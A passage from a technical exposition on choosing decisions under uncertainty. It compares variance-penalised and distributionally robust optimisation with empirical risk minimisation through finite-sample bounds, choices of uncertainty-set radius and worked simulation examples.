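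An infinite set of decisions needs a different count. Suppose we can pick $N$ decisions such that every other decision has, on every observation in the sample, a loss within $\epsilon$ of one of them. The smallest such $N$ is the covering number at scale $\epsilon$. Decisions that close together have nearly the same mean and standard deviation, so a bound for the $N$ representatives extends to all the others at a small cost. Maurer and Pontil use $\epsilon=1/n$ and samples of size $2n$, because their proof compares the real sample with an imaginary second one. With $K_n$ equal to ten times the largest covering number over such samples, they prove for $n\ge16$ that with probability at least $1-\delta$

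$$E_{P_0}[\ell(x,\xi)]\le\bar\ell(x)+\sqrt{\frac{18\,s^2(x)\ln(K_n/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{15\ln(K_n/\delta)}{n-1}\qquad\text{for all }x.$$

The constant 18 instead of 2 makes the standard-deviation term three times as large, even before we count the decisions.

For a decision with $d$ coordinates, the logarithm of the covering number usually grows like $d\ln n$. For classifiers, it is at most about the VC dimension times $\ln n$, where the VC dimension is the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. Some sets of functions have far larger covering numbers, since the definition requires closeness on every observation. *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (2026) calls this requirement restrictive and obtains the same rate of convergence from a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions.

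### Minimising the bound

Once the bound holds for all decisions, a natural choice is the decision with the smallest bound. The last term is the same for every decision, so this means minimising

$$\bar\ell(x)+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{s^2(x)}{n}}.$$

Maurer and Pontil named the method sample variance penalisation. With $\lambda=0$ it is ERM.

They also raised an obvious objection. If two decisions have the same sample average, the one with the higher variance is as likely to be better than it looks as worse, so why reject it? Their answer compares the chosen decision $\hat x$ with the truly best one, $x^*$. The true loss of $\hat x$ is at most its bound, which is no larger than the bound of $x^*$, because $\hat x$ has the smallest one. Since $x^*$ does not depend on the data, its bound is close to its true loss plus a multiple of its own standard deviation. With $\lambda=\sqrt{18\ln(3K_n/\delta)}$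 they get

$$E_{P_0}[\ell(\hat x,\xi)]-E_{P_0}[\ell(x^*,\xi)]\le\sqrt{\frac{32\,\mathrm{Var}[\ell(x^*,\xi)]\ln(3K_n/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{22\ln(3K_n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

The bound on excess loss does not depend on the variance of the other decisions' losses, because their own penalties already cover the risk of choosing them by mistake. If the best decision's loss has zero variance, the excess loss falls roughly as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

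Maurer and Pontil illustrate the gain from the penalty with a choice between two options. Option A always has loss 0.5, while option B has loss 1 with probability slightly above one half and 0 otherwise. If that probability is 0.55 and there are 100 observations, ERM chooses B whenever its sample average is below 0.5, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. With $\lambda=2.5$, the penalised method chooses B only if its average is 0.37 or lower, which happens in fewer than one in a thousand samples. Maurer and Pontil prove that when B's expected loss exceeds A's by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, ERM's excess loss cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

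The same caution leads to worse choices when the variable option is the better one. If the probability is instead 0.45, B is better on average by 0.05. ERM then picks B about 82 per cent of the time, and the penalised method only about 7 per cent. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows a large excess when the best decision has a large variance. Maurer and Pontil accept that their method is inferior when the better decisions vary more, but they call that situation "somewhat unnatural". For an investor it is normal, since assets with higher average returns usually carry more risk. Their assumption fits prediction better, where much of a good predictor's loss comes from many small sources of noise.

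They also simulated 10,000 problems, each a choice among 500 options whose means and variances were drawn at random, independently of each other. With samples of 10 to 500 observations, the penalty with $\lambda=2.5$ gave a consistently lower average true loss than ERM, although they note that the advantage was small compared with the loss of the best option.

### The guarantee for the robust decision

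Because the penalised objective is often non-convex, Duchi and Namkoong minimise the worst case over a χ² ball instead, and they prove that the guarantee survives. Let losses lie in a range of width $M$, let $R(x)$ be the worst-case expected loss over the ball of radius $\rho/n$, and let $\hat x$ now be the decision that minimises $R$. Choose a number $t$ and set $\rho\ge9t$. If the sample is not too small, then with high probability

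$$E_{P_0}[\ell(\hat x,\xi)]\le R(\hat x)+\frac{11M\rho}{3n}+\text{cover error}$$

and

$$E_{P_0}[\ell(\hat x,\xi)]\le\min_x\left\{E_{P_0}[\ell(x,\xi)]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}\mathrm{Var}[\ell(x,\xi)]}\right\}+\frac{19M\rho}{3n}+\text{cover error}.$$

The cover error is about $2\epsilon$, which is negligible if we take $\epsilon=M/n$. The upper inequality lets us compute an upper bound on the true loss from the optimal value of the robust problem. The lower inequality compares the robust decision with every alternative, including those with a low mean and a low variance.

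The proof starts from Maurer and Pontil's uniform bound, whose standard-deviation term is $3\sqrt{2ts^2/n}$. Because $\rho\ge9t$, this is at most $\sqrt{2\rho s^2/n}$, the penalty in the small-ball expansion. The expansion then enters twice:

- For every decision, the sample mean plus this penalty is at most $R(x)+2M\rho/n$. Adding the last term of the uniform bound, which is at most $5M\rho/(3n)$, gives the certificate.
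- The robust value of $\hat x$ is no larger than that of the best alternative $x$, and $R(x)$ is at most the sample mean of $x$ plus its penalty.

The last step replaces the sample mean and standard deviation of that one alternative with the true ones. Because the alternative is fixed, the ordinary Bernstein inequality suffices and the number of decisions does not matter. This step adds another $\sqrt{2t\,\mathrm{Var}/n}$, which Duchi and Namkoong round up to a second full penalty. Since $t\le\rho/9$, a factor of $4/3$ in front of the square root would be enough, instead of 2.

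The error of the χ² expansion is at most $2M\rho/n$. The uniform bound already contains a term of this order, so switching to the convex objective loosens the bound by only a constant factor.

### How large ρ has to be

The guarantee fails with probability at most $2(3N+1)e^{-t}$, where $N$ is the covering number at scale $\epsilon$ for samples of size $2n$. To keep this bound below $\delta$, $t$ must exceed $\ln N$, and $\rho$ must be at least $9t$.

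Suppose the decision has ten coordinates and can vary over a set of diameter 1, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and moving the decision a given distance changes the loss by at most that distance. Then $N$ is at most $(n+1)^{10}$. For 1,000 observations and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires $\rho\approx665$, and the certificate adds 2.4 to the robust value, which makes it useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. With a million observations, $\rho$ rises to about 1,290, but the certificate adds only 0.005. If the best decision has a loss variance of 0.01, the chosen decision's true loss is then within about 0.018 of the best decision's.

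These values of $\rho$ are much larger than the few units that a χ² quantile gives, and they are probably larger than necessary. In a simulation with 50 parameters, Duchi and Namkoong used $\rho=\ln(2/\delta)+d\ln(2nDL)$, where $D$ is the diameter of the set of decisions and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the decision. This formula has no factor of nine, but it still gives about 714 for one of their settings with 1,000 observations. Their certificate was meant to hold 95 per cent of the time, and it held in every run.

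### Regression with absolute errors

An example of Duchi and Namkoong's shows the advantage over ERM. An outcome $y$ equals $\beta^{*\top}z$ plus noise that is uniform between $-B$ and $B$ and independent of the features $z$. The features have length at most $L$, and we search for the $d$ coefficients in a set of diameter $D$, using the absolute error $|y-\beta^\top z|$ as the loss. At the true coefficients $\beta^*$, the loss is the absolute value of the noise, which has mean $B/2$ and variance $B^2/12$. A bad choice of coefficients could produce a loss as large as $M=DL+B$.

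The robust guarantee contains the standard deviation of the loss at $\beta^*$, so its leading term is of order

$$B\sqrt{\frac{d\ln n}{n}}.$$

The size of the search space enters only through the remainder, of order $(DL+B)\,d\ln n/n$. A common bound for ERM instead uses the fact that a loss between 0 and $M$ has a variance of at most $M$ times its mean. This turns $B^2/12$ into $(DL+B)B/2$, and the leading term becomes

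$$\sqrt{\frac{(DL+B)B}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{d\ln n}{n}}.$$

Suppose that $B=1$, $DL=99$ and all unspecified constants are 1. With ten coefficients and 1.4 million observations, $\sqrt{d\ln n/n}$ is about 0.01. The bound on the excess loss is $0.071+0.010=0.081$ for ERM and $0.003+0.010=0.013$ for the robust method. The remainder of 0.010 makes up most of the robust bound even in this large a sample. The term that depends only on the noise would dominate only if $n/(d\ln n)$ were roughly twelve times as large.

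Both figures are upper bounds, so ERM's larger bound does not prove that it does worse. Duchi and Namkoong call the ERM bound naive. A better analysis of ERM uses the difference between a decision's loss and the best decision's loss, as *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) explains. Most of the noise is common to both losses and cancels. If the variance of the difference shrinks in proportion to the excess loss, which is the Bernstein condition, ERM's excess loss can fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

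The condition holds in this example near the true coefficients. If a prediction is off by $u$, with $|u|\le B$, the expected absolute error rises by $u^2/(2B)$. The two losses differ by at most $|u|$, so the variance of their difference is at most $2B$ times the excess loss. By standard large-sample theory for median regression, ERM's average excess loss is then about $Bd/(2n)$, provided no feature is redundant. In the numerical example this is about 0.000004, thousands of times smaller than either bound, and it depends on neither $D$ nor $L$.

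The robust method also gains from this kind of curvature. Duchi and Namkoong show that if the true expected loss rises quadratically around a single best decision, the robust decision converges as fast as ERM under the same conditions, provided $\rho$ is at most of order $d\ln(n/d)$. Proving that ERM is worse requires a specific problem where it fails, such as the choice between options A and B, or Duchi and Namkoong's median problem, which belongs with the comparisons on new data.

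### Richer sets of decisions

Covering numbers are too large to be useful for some flexible models, such as regression functions that can take almost any smooth shape. For these, Duchi and Namkoong prove a version of the guarantee based on local Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions with small second moments can match random signs. For curves with a limited average squared slope, $\rho$ must grow as $n^{1/3}$, so the penalty is of order $n^{-1/3}$ standard deviations. This version also multiplies the mean loss by $1+2\sqrt{2\rho/n}$, which cancels the benefit of low variance if the best decision has a sizeable mean loss and hardly any variance.

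Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, argue that a penalty proportional to the standard deviation is "too aggressive" for rich model classes, and that the distributionally robust version has similar limitations because it is nearly the same penalty. If the logarithm of the covering number at scale $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-2a}$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1, the sampling error over all losses with variance about $v$ is of order $\sqrt{v^{1-a}/n}$, which grows more slowly with $v$ than $\sqrt v$ does. A multiple of $\sqrt v$ large enough for the losses with the smallest variance is therefore too large for the others.

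Their estimator uses the slower-growing penalty. It splits the data in two, estimates the lowest achievable mean loss by ERM on one half, and on the other half penalises the average squared distance of the losses from that estimate. For $a=\tfrac12$, a loss range of order 1, a variance of 0.01 and a million observations, the leading term of the guarantee falls from about 0.001 to 0.0003, again with constants set to 1. For models with a finite VC dimension the improvement is smaller, with a factor that depends on the variance replacing $\sqrt{\ln n}$. The estimator can be harder to compute, because the penalty increases as a loss drops further below the estimated mean, which can make the objective non-convex, as the direct standard-deviation penalty can.

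*Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (2019) extends the centred penalty to losses that depend on a quantity we must first estimate, such as the loss of a treatment rule when it depends on each patient's probability of having received the treatment. If the class of rules has VC dimension $d$ and the error in the estimated quantity shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the excess loss is still of order $\sqrt{d\,\mathrm{Var}/n}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the best rule's loss.

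### Guarantees that do not count the decisions

If the uncertainty set contains the true distribution, a guarantee needs no covering numbers at all. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe that in this case

$$E_{P_0}[\ell(\hat x,\xi)]\le R(\hat x)\le R(x^*),$$

where the left inequality holds because $R$ is a worst case over a set that includes $P_0$, and the right one because $\hat x$ minimises $R$. The excess loss is therefore at most $R(x^*)$ minus the true loss of $x^*$. This depends on the loss of the best decision alone, however many others there were.

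The difficulty is then choosing a set that contains $P_0$. If $\xi$ has a continuous distribution, a χ² ball around the sample never does, so this argument does not cover the small balls behind the standard-deviation formula. Zeng and Lam concentrate on sets based on maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between two distributions' expectations over a family of smooth test functions. High dimension affects this distance less than others.

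One can also analyse the fitting procedure instead of the decisions it might have chosen. A procedure is stable if replacing one observation barely changes its output. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) bounds the gap between a stable procedure's true and sample loss by a stability term plus a sampling error that depends on the variance of the fitted function. The bound also covers procedures without a variance penalty, so low variance makes the sample loss a more reliable estimate of the true loss even if the procedure did not optimise for it.

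These guarantees generally assume independent observations, but *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) adapts the variance penalty to observations that depend on earlier ones. Such dependence reduces the effective sample size, which makes it easier for a noisy option to look good by luck. In a simulated choice among options, dividing the variance by the effective sample size and penalising the square root of the result clearly beat ERM.

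## How large should the uncertainty set be?

The guarantee for the robust decision required a very large set, with ρ about 665 for ten coordinates and 1,000 observations. Whether such a large set is necessary depends on its purpose. Some decision-makers want the set to contain the true distribution, while others only want the robust value to be a reliable upper bound on the best achievable expected loss, or a decision that does well on new data. The radii needed for these purposes can easily differ by a factor of ten.

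### Containing the true distribution

If the set contains $P_0$, the worst-case expected loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss of every decision. Suppose $\xi$ can take only $k$ values. In large samples, $2n$ times the divergence between the true probabilities and the observed frequencies follows a χ² distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For the set to contain $P_0$ with 95 per cent probability, ρ must therefore be half the 95th percentile of that distribution. This gives ρ = 4.7 when $k = 5$ and ρ = 15.1 when $k = 20$.

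These sets are larger than necessary for bounding a single expected loss. In *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Lam (2016) simulated a shop that orders 30 units before it knows the demand. In each of 1,000 trials, Lam drew 30 demands and computed the lowest and highest expected cost over the ball. The interval between them should have contained the true expected cost 95 per cent of the time, but it did so in 99.6 per cent of trials with five possible demands and in every trial with ten or more. The textbook interval, the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors ($s/\sqrt n$), contained the true expected cost about 95 per cent of the time. With twenty possible demands, the ball adds about 5.5 standard errors to the mean.

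If $P_0$ is continuous, no divergence ball around the empirical distribution contains it. One could first smooth the sample into a density, but Lam points out that choosing the radius then becomes a hard statistical problem.

A Wasserstein ball can contain a continuous distribution, but its radius must then shrink slowly as the sample grows. Gao cites a result by Esfahani and Kuhn that requires a radius of order $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates of $\xi$. For 20 assets this is $n^{-1/20}$, so the radius for a million observations is still half the radius for one. This is because a sample in many dimensions is sparse, and most of the probability in $P_0$ lies far from the nearest observation.

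Some recent work still chooses the radius this way. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) studies problems in which the distribution changes with the decision, as demand changes with price. With a chosen probability, its sets contain the true distributions for all decisions at once. One part of the radius grows with the gaps between the decisions already tried, and the other depends on that probability.

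### Empirical likelihood

Much smaller balls are enough to bound an expected loss. The reason comes from empirical likelihood, a method that the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988. Give the $n$ observed losses weights $w_i$ that sum to one. The likelihood of the sample under these weights is their product, which is largest when every weight is $1/n$. To test whether the true mean loss could be $\mu$, Owen takes the most likely weights that have this mean and compares them with equal weights:

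$$R(\mu)=\max\Big\{\prod_{i=1}^n n w_i \;:\; \sum_i w_i\ell_i=\mu\Big\}.$$

Owen proved that, for independent observations with a finite, positive variance, $-2\log R$ at the true mean converges to a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom. The 95th percentile of that distribution is 3.84, so the values of $\mu$ with $-2\log R(\mu)\le3.84$ form a 95 per cent confidence interval.

The average of $-\log(nw_i)$ is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. The condition therefore holds exactly when some reweighting with mean $\mu$ lies in a ball of radius $3.84/(2n)$, and the ends of Owen's interval are the smallest and largest expected losses over that ball.

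The chi-squared distribution has one degree of freedom because only one number, the mean loss, is uncertain. By the small-ball formula, moving the mean from $\bar\ell$ to $\mu$ requires a divergence of about $(\mu-\bar\ell)^2/(2s^2)$. Multiplying this by $2n$ gives $n(\mu-\bar\ell)^2/s^2$, the squared distance between the two means, measured in standard errors. When $\mu$ is the true mean, this is approximately the square of a standard normal variable, however many values $\xi$ can take.

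When Lam used a ball of radius $3.84/(2n)$ in the shop example, the interval contained the true cost in 94 to 95 per cent of trials. With five possible demands, such a ball contains the true distribution $P_0$ only about 57 per cent of the time. The interval is still valid because the ball only needs to contain some distribution with the same expected loss as $P_0$.

### Bounding the best achievable loss

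Duchi and colleagues extended Owen's result from a single mean to the best achievable expected loss, $\min_x E_{P_0}[\ell(x,\xi)]$, and to any divergence function that is three times differentiable near 1. They assume that the conditions for their uniform expansion hold and that the best decision is unique. Under these assumptions, the optimal value of the robust problem over a ball of radius $\rho/n$ is an upper confidence bound on the best achievable loss.

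A χ² variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 2.706 with probability 0.10. In large samples, the true value is above the interval in half of these cases and below it in the other half, so $\rho=2.706$ gives a 95 per cent one-sided bound. In their normalisation, where $\varphi''(1)=2$, the penalty is $\sqrt{\rho\,s^2/n}$, and the bound is approximately

$$\min_x\left\{\bar\ell(x)+\sqrt{2.706}\,\frac{s(x)}{\sqrt n}\right\}=\min_x\left\{\bar\ell(x)+1.645\,\frac{s(x)}{\sqrt n}\right\},$$

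the smallest of the usual one-sided confidence bounds. With $\varphi''(1)=1$, the same ball has $\rho=1.353$. The radius must be of order $1/n$ because the sampling error of a mean is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the penalty grows with the square root of the radius.

In the earlier example of a share fund and a deposit, the fund's ten-year record has a mean loss of −2 and a standard deviation of 10. The bound for the fund is $-2+16.45/\sqrt{10}=3.2$, and the worst distribution raises the probability of a bad year from 0.5 to 0.76. The deposit has a certain loss of −1, so the robust investor buys only the deposit. The robust investor would need a 271-year record with the same even split of good and bad years to buy the fund.

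If several decisions tie for best, the optimiser picks the one that looks best on the sample, and the bound fails more often. For tied decisions with independent losses, the 95 per cent bound holds about 90 per cent of the time when there are two and about 60 per cent when there are ten. Lam and Zhou's method in *The Empirical Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Uncertainty in Sample Average Approximation* (2016) does not need a unique optimum, but Duchi and colleagues point out that its intervals are too wide.

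Dependence between observations also matters. If it doubles the variance of the sample mean, a two-sided 95 per cent interval that assumes independence contains the true value only about 83 per cent of the time. To correct for this, Duchi and colleagues split the sample into blocks and estimate the error from the differences between blocks.

All these results are for large samples. Duchi and colleagues tested two-sided 95 per cent intervals, with $\rho=3.84$, in 1,250 simulations for each sample size. The table shows the percentage of intervals that contained the best achievable value.

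| Observations | Portfolio of 20 assets | Stock of several goods | CVaR with heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | 30 | 29 |
| 100 | 91 | 78 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 93 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 96 | 95 | 67 |
| 100,000 | not run | not run | 94 |

Intervals based on the normal approximation did better in small samples. With 20 observations, they contained the true value 89 per cent of the time for the portfolio and 91 per cent for the stock problem. With 1,000 observations, they contained it 98 per cent of the time for the heavy-tailed CVaR. One likely reason for the difference is that reweighting a sample can't produce a loss larger than the largest one observed.

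### Bounding every decision at once

In large samples, the robust decision settles near the unique best decision, so only the sampling error at that decision matters. Requiring the bound to hold for all decisions at once is stricter, but a planner might need this if the chosen plan must keep an expected cost below a limit. A fixed ρ is too small for this because, as with the empirical Bernstein bound, the bounds for different decisions can fail on different samples.

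Lam worked out how much larger the ball must be. At each decision, the squared sampling error in standard errors is approximately a χ² variable with one degree of freedom. Lam replaces 3.84 with $q$, the 95th percentile of the largest of these variables over all decisions. For a decision with one coordinate, $q$ approximately solves

$$P(\chi^2_1\ge q)+\frac{L}{\pi}\,e^{-q/2}=0.05,$$

where $L$ measures how much the correlation between the losses of neighbouring decisions changes over the whole range. If the losses at the two ends of the range are uncorrelated, $L$ is at least $\pi/2$. Then $q$ is at least about 5.5, and the bound adds 2.35 standard errors instead of 1.96.

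Lam then checked the intervals for 20 order quantities together, with five possible demands and samples of 20 to 80. All 20 intervals were correct in 86 to 87 per cent of trials with the fixed value 3.84, 94 to 95 per cent with $q$, and 98 to 99 per cent with a ball large enough to contain the true distribution. For continuous demand, they were all correct in 82 to 85 per cent of trials with the fixed value and 93 to 96 per cent with $q$.

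The table compares values of ρ for $\varphi''(1)=1$ and 95 per cent confidence. The right-hand column gives the approximate penalty, in standard errors, for small balls.

| What the ball must do | ρ | Standard errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the best achievable loss, one-sided | 1.35 | 1.645 |
| Bound 1,000 decisions with uncorrelated losses, one-sided | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| Contain a distribution on 20 values | 15.1 | 5.5 |
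| Contain a distribution on 100 values | 62 | 11.1 |
| Meet the finite-sample theorem, ten coordinates, $n=1{,}000$ | 665 | 36 |

Lam's $q$ is far smaller than the finite-sample theorem requires because Lam's result holds only in the limit of large samples, for a fixed set of decisions. The theorem also covers finite samples, and its proof uses conservative constants. Both results require a larger ball for a richer set of decisions.

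### Wasserstein balls that need not contain the truth

Wasserstein balls can also be much smaller if they need not contain $P_0$. Blanchet and co-authors required only that the ball contain some distribution under which the best decision under $P_0$ is also optimal. Gao notes that this requirement gives a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, but only as the sample grows while the dimension stays fixed.

Gao obtains the same rate for finite samples, assuming that for some constant $\tau$ every distribution $Q$ satisfies

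$$W_p(Q,P_0)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)}.$$

The probability that $n$ draws from $P_0$ look like draws from $Q$ is roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_0)}$. So, except with probability about $e^{-t}$, the sample average of the loss is at least the smallest expected loss among distributions with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_0)\le t/n$. By the transportation inequality, all these distributions are within a Wasserstein distance of $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$ from $P_0$, so the sample average falls short of the true loss by at most the penalty for that radius. The radius shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ whatever the dimension of the data.

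To cover all decisions, Gao increases the radius to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,(t+\ln N)}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the covering number of the set of decisions at scale $1/n$. For orders 1 and 2, under smoothness conditions on the loss, the robust value then bounds the true loss of every decision up to a remainder of order $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. For a decision with $d$ coordinates, the radius is of order $\sqrt{d\ln n/n}$. Gao also uses finer complexity measures, which sometimes remove the dependence on dimension.

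At order 1, the inequality holds exactly when $E[e^{a\|\xi\|^2}]$ is finite for some positive $a$, which excludes many heavy-tailed distributions. Order 2 is stricter and also excludes the river that peaked at either 2 or 8 metres. Shifting a small probability $\epsilon$ from one level to the other gives a squared distance of $36\epsilon$ but a KL divergence of only about $2\epsilon^2$, so the inequality fails for every $\tau$. This exclusion is necessary because the order-2 penalty for that record was almost zero, although the sample average could easily be wrong.

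### Choosing a point on the frontier

A valid upper bound doesn't guarantee a good decision on new data. A common way to choose the radius is cross-validation, which fits the decision on part of the data, measures its average loss on the rest, and picks the radius with the lowest loss. Gotoh and colleagues argue in their calibration paper that this ignores most of the benefit of robustness, because a small δ changes the mean of the loss much less than the variance.

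They estimate both by bootstrap, that is, by treating the sample as the true distribution and drawing new samples from it:

1. Draw $n$ observations from the sample with replacement.
2. Solve the robust problem on the new sample for each δ on a grid.
3. Compute the mean and variance of each solution's reward on the original sample.
4. Repeat many times. For each δ, average the means and the variances, and add the variance of the means across repetitions to the average variance.

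Plotting the mean against the variance for every δ gives the robust mean-variance frontier. The user picks a point on it beyond which reducing the variance further would worsen the mean too much.

Gotoh and colleagues' portfolio test with exponential utility uses a KL penalty and 50 monthly returns on the ten industry portfolios, from April 1968 to June 1972. Every positive δ lowered the estimated expected utility, so tuning on the mean alone would select $\delta=0$, which is plain ERM. At $\delta=3$, however, the variance of utility was 42 per cent lower than at $\delta=0$, and expected utility was only 0.07 per cent lower. They consider any δ between 2 and 5 reasonable.

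They also computed the δ that corresponds to a KL ball containing the true distribution with a given probability. It was 55 for 90 per cent, 58 for 95 and 63 for 99. All three lie at the extremely cautious end of the frontier, so changing the confidence level hardly changes the portfolio. On three later 50-month periods, up to March 1985, these portfolios had low variance but substantially lower expected utility.

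The much smaller ball that bounds the best achievable loss would probably have given a reasonable portfolio here. With 50 observations, its radius is $1.353/50\approx0.027$. By the conversion $\delta=\sqrt{2r/V}$, δ is about 2.3 if the monthly standard deviation of utility is 10 per cent, and about 4.7 if it is 5 per cent.

The other experiment with real data is a logistic regression that diagnoses breast cancer from ten measurements on 569 cases. A little robustness improved both the mean and the variance of the log-likelihood. The mean was highest at $\delta=0.2$, where it was 1.1 per cent better than for ordinary maximum likelihood, with 33 per cent less variance. At $\delta=0.4$ the mean was about the same as for maximum likelihood, with almost 40 per cent less variance. In a further test, Gotoh and colleagues fitted the model with three measurements on half of the cases and evaluated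 it on the other half. The values of $\delta$ chosen using the bootstrap frontier also gave a good log-likelihood on the held-out half.

To check the bootstrap against a known distribution, they simulated an inventory problem with samples of 10, 30 and 50 demands. The shape of the bootstrap frontier approached that of the real out-of-sample frontier as the sample grew. Only the shape matters for choosing δ, because a user who sees the same trade-off will make the same choice even if the level of the curve is wrong.

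The frontier does not determine how much expected reward to give up for lower variance, so the user still has to make that choice, as with Markowitz's λ. Someone who cares only about the average result and trusts the data has no reason to accept even a 0.07 per cent loss. The theory of Gotoh and colleagues covers small δ and strictly concave rewards, and they find that the benefits diminish as δ grows. They also describe a way to avoid choosing δ directly, in which the user sets a target for the worst-case expected reward and takes the largest δ that still meets it.

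### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods use more of the data to set the radius, but their aims differ. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) builds a ball meant to contain the true distribution, using one model to predict its centre and another to predict its radius. A split-conformal step then measures the prediction error on held-out data and adjusts the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with the required probability in finite samples. A good prediction of the centre can make this ball smaller than one centred on the raw sample.

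*Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) replaces the single radius with a vector of local radii. The method simulates samples from several candidate distributions and measures the discrepancy between each sample and its source. The average discrepancies determine the relative sizes of the radii, and a linear programme finds how much to scale them up.

*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius according to how often the robust value is an upper bound on the true cost. The simulations use a purchasing problem in which each unit costs 1 and each unit of shortage costs 20. The procedure solves the problem again for every radius on a grid and, if none reaches the target frequency, doubles the largest radius until one does. This protects against persistent model error, which a radius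 that shrinks automatically with $n$ would eventually fail to cover. The resulting decision may be cautious, since the procedure doesn't use the average cost on validation data to choose the radius.

*(Non-Parametric) Bootstrap Robust Optimization for Portfolios and Trading Strategies* resamples the return history many times, computes a portfolio's mean-variance utility on each resample, and maximises a low percentile of the results, such as the 25th. The percentile takes the place of a radius. If we leave out the variance term and the returns are independent, the 25th percentile of the resampled mean is about 0.67 standard errors below the sample mean. A divergence ball with $\rho\approx0.23$ gives the same penalty, and its radius is about a sixth of that for the one-sided 95 per cent bound.

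## Does it beat empirical risk minimisation on new data?

Even with a well-chosen radius, the robust decision may not have a lower expected loss on new data than the ERM decision. The best examples in favour of the robust method are problems in which the loss of the best decision does not vary. If that loss does vary and the problem is smooth, ERM is at least as good in large samples, and either method can be slightly better in moderate ones.

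### A median problem that favours the robust decision

Duchi and Namkoong constructed a problem in which ERM does badly. The uncertain quantity $\xi$ is 0 with a small probability $p$, and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. We choose a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

$$\ell(x,\xi)=|x-\xi|-|\xi|.$$

The expected loss is $p|x|$, so the best decision is the median, $x=0$.

ERM returns the sample median, so it chooses 1 if more than half of the observations are 1, and −1 if more than half are −1. Either mistake adds $p$ to the expected loss. Duchi and Namkoong set $p=1/\sqrt n$, which makes zeros too rare to prevent these mistakes reliably. They prove that ERM's excess loss is at least $1/\sqrt n$ with probability at least 0.088 for every $n\ge20$. For large $n$, the normal approximation gives a probability of about 0.32.

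The guarantee for the robust decision includes the standard deviation of the loss at the best decision. In this problem the best decision is $x=0$, where the loss is 0 for every $\xi$, so the standard deviation is zero and only the remainder of order $\rho/n$ is left. With $\rho=3\log n$, the robust decision's excess loss is at most $45\log n/n$ with probability at least $1-4/n$.

As $n$ grows, $45\log n/n$ shrinks much faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but it is smaller only when $\sqrt n$ exceeds $45\log n$, which takes about 330,000 observations. For smaller samples the bound is uninformative, because every decision between −1 and 1 has an excess loss of at most $1/\sqrt n$.

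The robust decision does much better than its bound. For a positive $x$ the loss is $-x$ when $\xi=1$ and $x$ otherwise, so the worst-case expected loss is lower at $x=1$ than at 0 only if the share of 1s in the sample exceeds one half by about $\tfrac12\sqrt{2\rho/n}$. The expected share is $\tfrac12-1/(2\sqrt n)$ and its standard error is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the share must be $1+\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard errors above its expected value. Even with the small ball ($\rho=1.353$) that bounds the best achievable loss, a mistake in either direction happens in only 0.8 per cent of samples, compared with 32 per cent for ERM.

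A second example in the same paper shows the drawback of this caution. The variable $\xi$ is 1 with probability $(1+p)/2$ and −1 otherwise, and the loss is $|x-\xi|$. The best decision is $x=1$, while $x=0$ always gives a loss of 1, which is $p$ worse on average. Duchi and Namkoong point out that ERM sometimes chooses −1, with an excess loss of $2p$, whereas the robust method rarely does. But the robust method often chooses 0 instead of 1. The table gives each method's average excess loss for $p=1/\sqrt n$, as a multiple of $1/\sqrt n$, using the normal approximation.

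| Problem | ERM | Robust, $\rho=1.353$ | Robust, $\rho=3\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best decision has zero variance | 0.32 | 0.008 | almost 0 |
| Zero-variance decision is second best | 0.32 | 0.74 | almost 1 |

Maurer and Pontil's choice between a steady and a variable option had the same asymmetry.

An ordinary penalty on the size of $x$ would also solve the three-point problem, because it pulls the decision towards 0. But if we add 5 to every observation, that penalty still pulls towards 0, which is now the wrong number. The robust decision also moves by 5, because its penalty depends on the losses rather than on the distance of $x$ from a fixed point.

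### Zero variance at the best decision

The term $-|\xi|$ in the loss is essential for the robust method, although it does not affect ERM because it does not depend on the decision. It is minus the loss of the best decision, $x=0$, so it makes the variance there exactly zero. Duchi and Namkoong call measuring every loss relative to the best decision's "admittedly contrived", and in practice this would require knowing the best decision.

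Jin, Laeven and Lam reran the problem with the plain absolute error $|x-\xi|$ in *A New Distributionally Robust Optimization Model Based on Maxiance Regularization*. They used 1,000 observations, $p=0.01$ and a KL ball of radius 0.0108, and counted how often the estimate fell within 0.01 of the true median. ERM succeeded in 26 of 100 trials and the robust method in 50. With $|\xi|$ subtracted, the same ball would have kept the estimate at 0 in practically every trial, because the share of 1s would have had to be five standard errors above its expected value to move it. An estimate of 0.02 also counts as a failure, just as an estimate of 1 does, and with $p=0.01$ even an estimate of 1 raises the expected loss by only 0.01.

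Duchi and Namkoong's simulation also has a best decision with zero variance. The decision has 50 coordinates, and the loss is

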